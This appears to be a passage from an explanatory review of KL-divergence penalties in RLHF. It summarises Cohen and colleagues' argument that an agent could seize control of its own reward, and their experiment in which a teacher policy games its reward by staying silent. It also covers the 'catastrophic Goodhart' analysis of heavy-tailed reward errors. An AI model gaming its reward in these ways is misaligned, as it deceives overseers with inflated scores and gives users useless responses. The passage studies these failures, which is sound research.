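The theorem implies a catastrophe only if one also assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because an agent could secure it by taking control of its own reward, and that the agent is clever enough to see this. The program's length matters too. A limit of 20 nats allows only 29 extra bits, while a 100-byte program would require about 555 nats, far more than early designers allowed for one response. But the theorem concerns an agent's whole lifetime, and at 10 nats per response the total passes 555 after 56 responses.

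Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. The policy was rewarded for how positive the student's replies were, as scored by a sentiment classifier. They found that an ordinary fixed penalty was either too weak once the policy found a rewarding strategy or too strong for it to learn anything. They instead built the limit into the policy's architecture, allowing a total of 10 or 20 nats of divergence over a conversation of 256 tokens.

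With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher policy learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The policy used most of its budget in the first few turns, and after that silence was easy to keep up because the reference model also predicted more of it. The policy also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty turns. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

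Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than from the model of that behaviour. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, although the divergence per token was lower. Designers who compare budgets per token can therefore miss how far a policy has moved.

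The best reply is that early RLHF gave the policy much less to exploit. InstructGPT's training task ended after a single response, so a policy could not gain by waiting for a strange event or by steering a later conversation. Language models are also not ideal Bayesian predictors, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not confirm that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general. The experiment does support the claim that a policy can learn a simple, repetitive and unhelpful habit within a modest KL budget. The stock therapy recommendations that Bai and colleagues saw are a milder example of such a habit.

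Cohen and colleagues would also keep an anchor, but they would change the reference model. They prefer KL to total variation distance, another common measure, because a policy with finite KL divergence can never do what the reference model rules out completely. Their reference model would give each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that remains plausible, and would use the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, a policy within a given KL limit of this cautious model is within the same limit of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build such a model.

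### When the reward has extreme errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, attribute the weakness to the reward. They write the score U as the true quality V plus an error X, and examine how often the reference model's responses receive extreme scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed, some policy has both an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

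The policy in the proof copies the reference model almost all the time and raises the chance of a score above some huge value t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)},$$

which shrinks to zero as t grows, because the logarithm grows more slowly than t. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. To gain 10 points, the policy can produce a response scoring above 10,000 once in every thousand tries, at a cost of 0.02 nats. If scores followed a normal distribution with variance 1, the same gain would cost 50 nats.

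If the extreme scores are all error, the policy's true quality is no better than the reference model's, however high it scores. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They think it is likely if errors are heavy-tailed and a controller holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as the 2019 rule did. Once the average score is large, the policy gains more reward by making rare errors more extreme than by keeping ordinary responses good.

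If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty instead improves true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. The factor e^(U/β) splits into e^(V/β) for quality and e^(X/β) for error, and as long as the averages are finite, the optimal policy selects for quality just as it would if there were no error.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found approximately normal scores, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model overrates. The best one they found scored about 1.9 points above average, but its probability under the chat model that served as reference was e^(−1340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from the reference by 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points.

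In practice, PPO may also fail to find these policies because it can reinforce only the responses it samples. In the example above, a score over 10,000 has a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference model, and a run of two million responses would almost certainly never include one. The theorem shows that the penalty allows these policies, not that training would find them. Designers can also bound the reward, although Kwa and colleagues warn that this creates errors where extreme values are real, as with profits from trading stocks.

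The true quality of Gao and colleagues' policies fell even though the reward model's errors were light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these errors depended on quality, so that the responses the reward model overrated were also worse. They conclude that the KL term alone can't explain RLHF's success.

A quantilizer does only a little better when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also studied keeping only responses that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, the average quality of those responses falls back to the reference model's. The bound on harm still holds, so a quantilizer can limit the damage from a bad reward model, but it can't make the selected responses good.

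### Which choices fit the imitation view

A designer who believed that resembling people makes a model safe would choose demonstrators carefully, keep the reference model frozen, and tightly limit total divergence. OpenAI did the first two for InstructGPT, and Anthropic returned to the same starting model in every round. These choices also have a practical explanation, since they keep the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably. The designers most clearly wanted resemblance to human text for its own sake in the 2019 style tasks.

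The other settings are hard to explain as anything but practical choices. Ziegler and colleagues introduced the controller to make runs comparable. InstructGPT's researchers chose β by how people rated the results, and the weight of the pretraining mix by scores on two reading-comprehension tests. Bai and colleagues kept a penalty that they suspected was unnecessary. WebGPT's developers partly replaced tuning the penalty with early stopping, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid overoptimization. DeepSeek later updated the reference model during training so that the policy could explore further from its starting point. Someone who valued that starting point for its humanity would have had reason to object.
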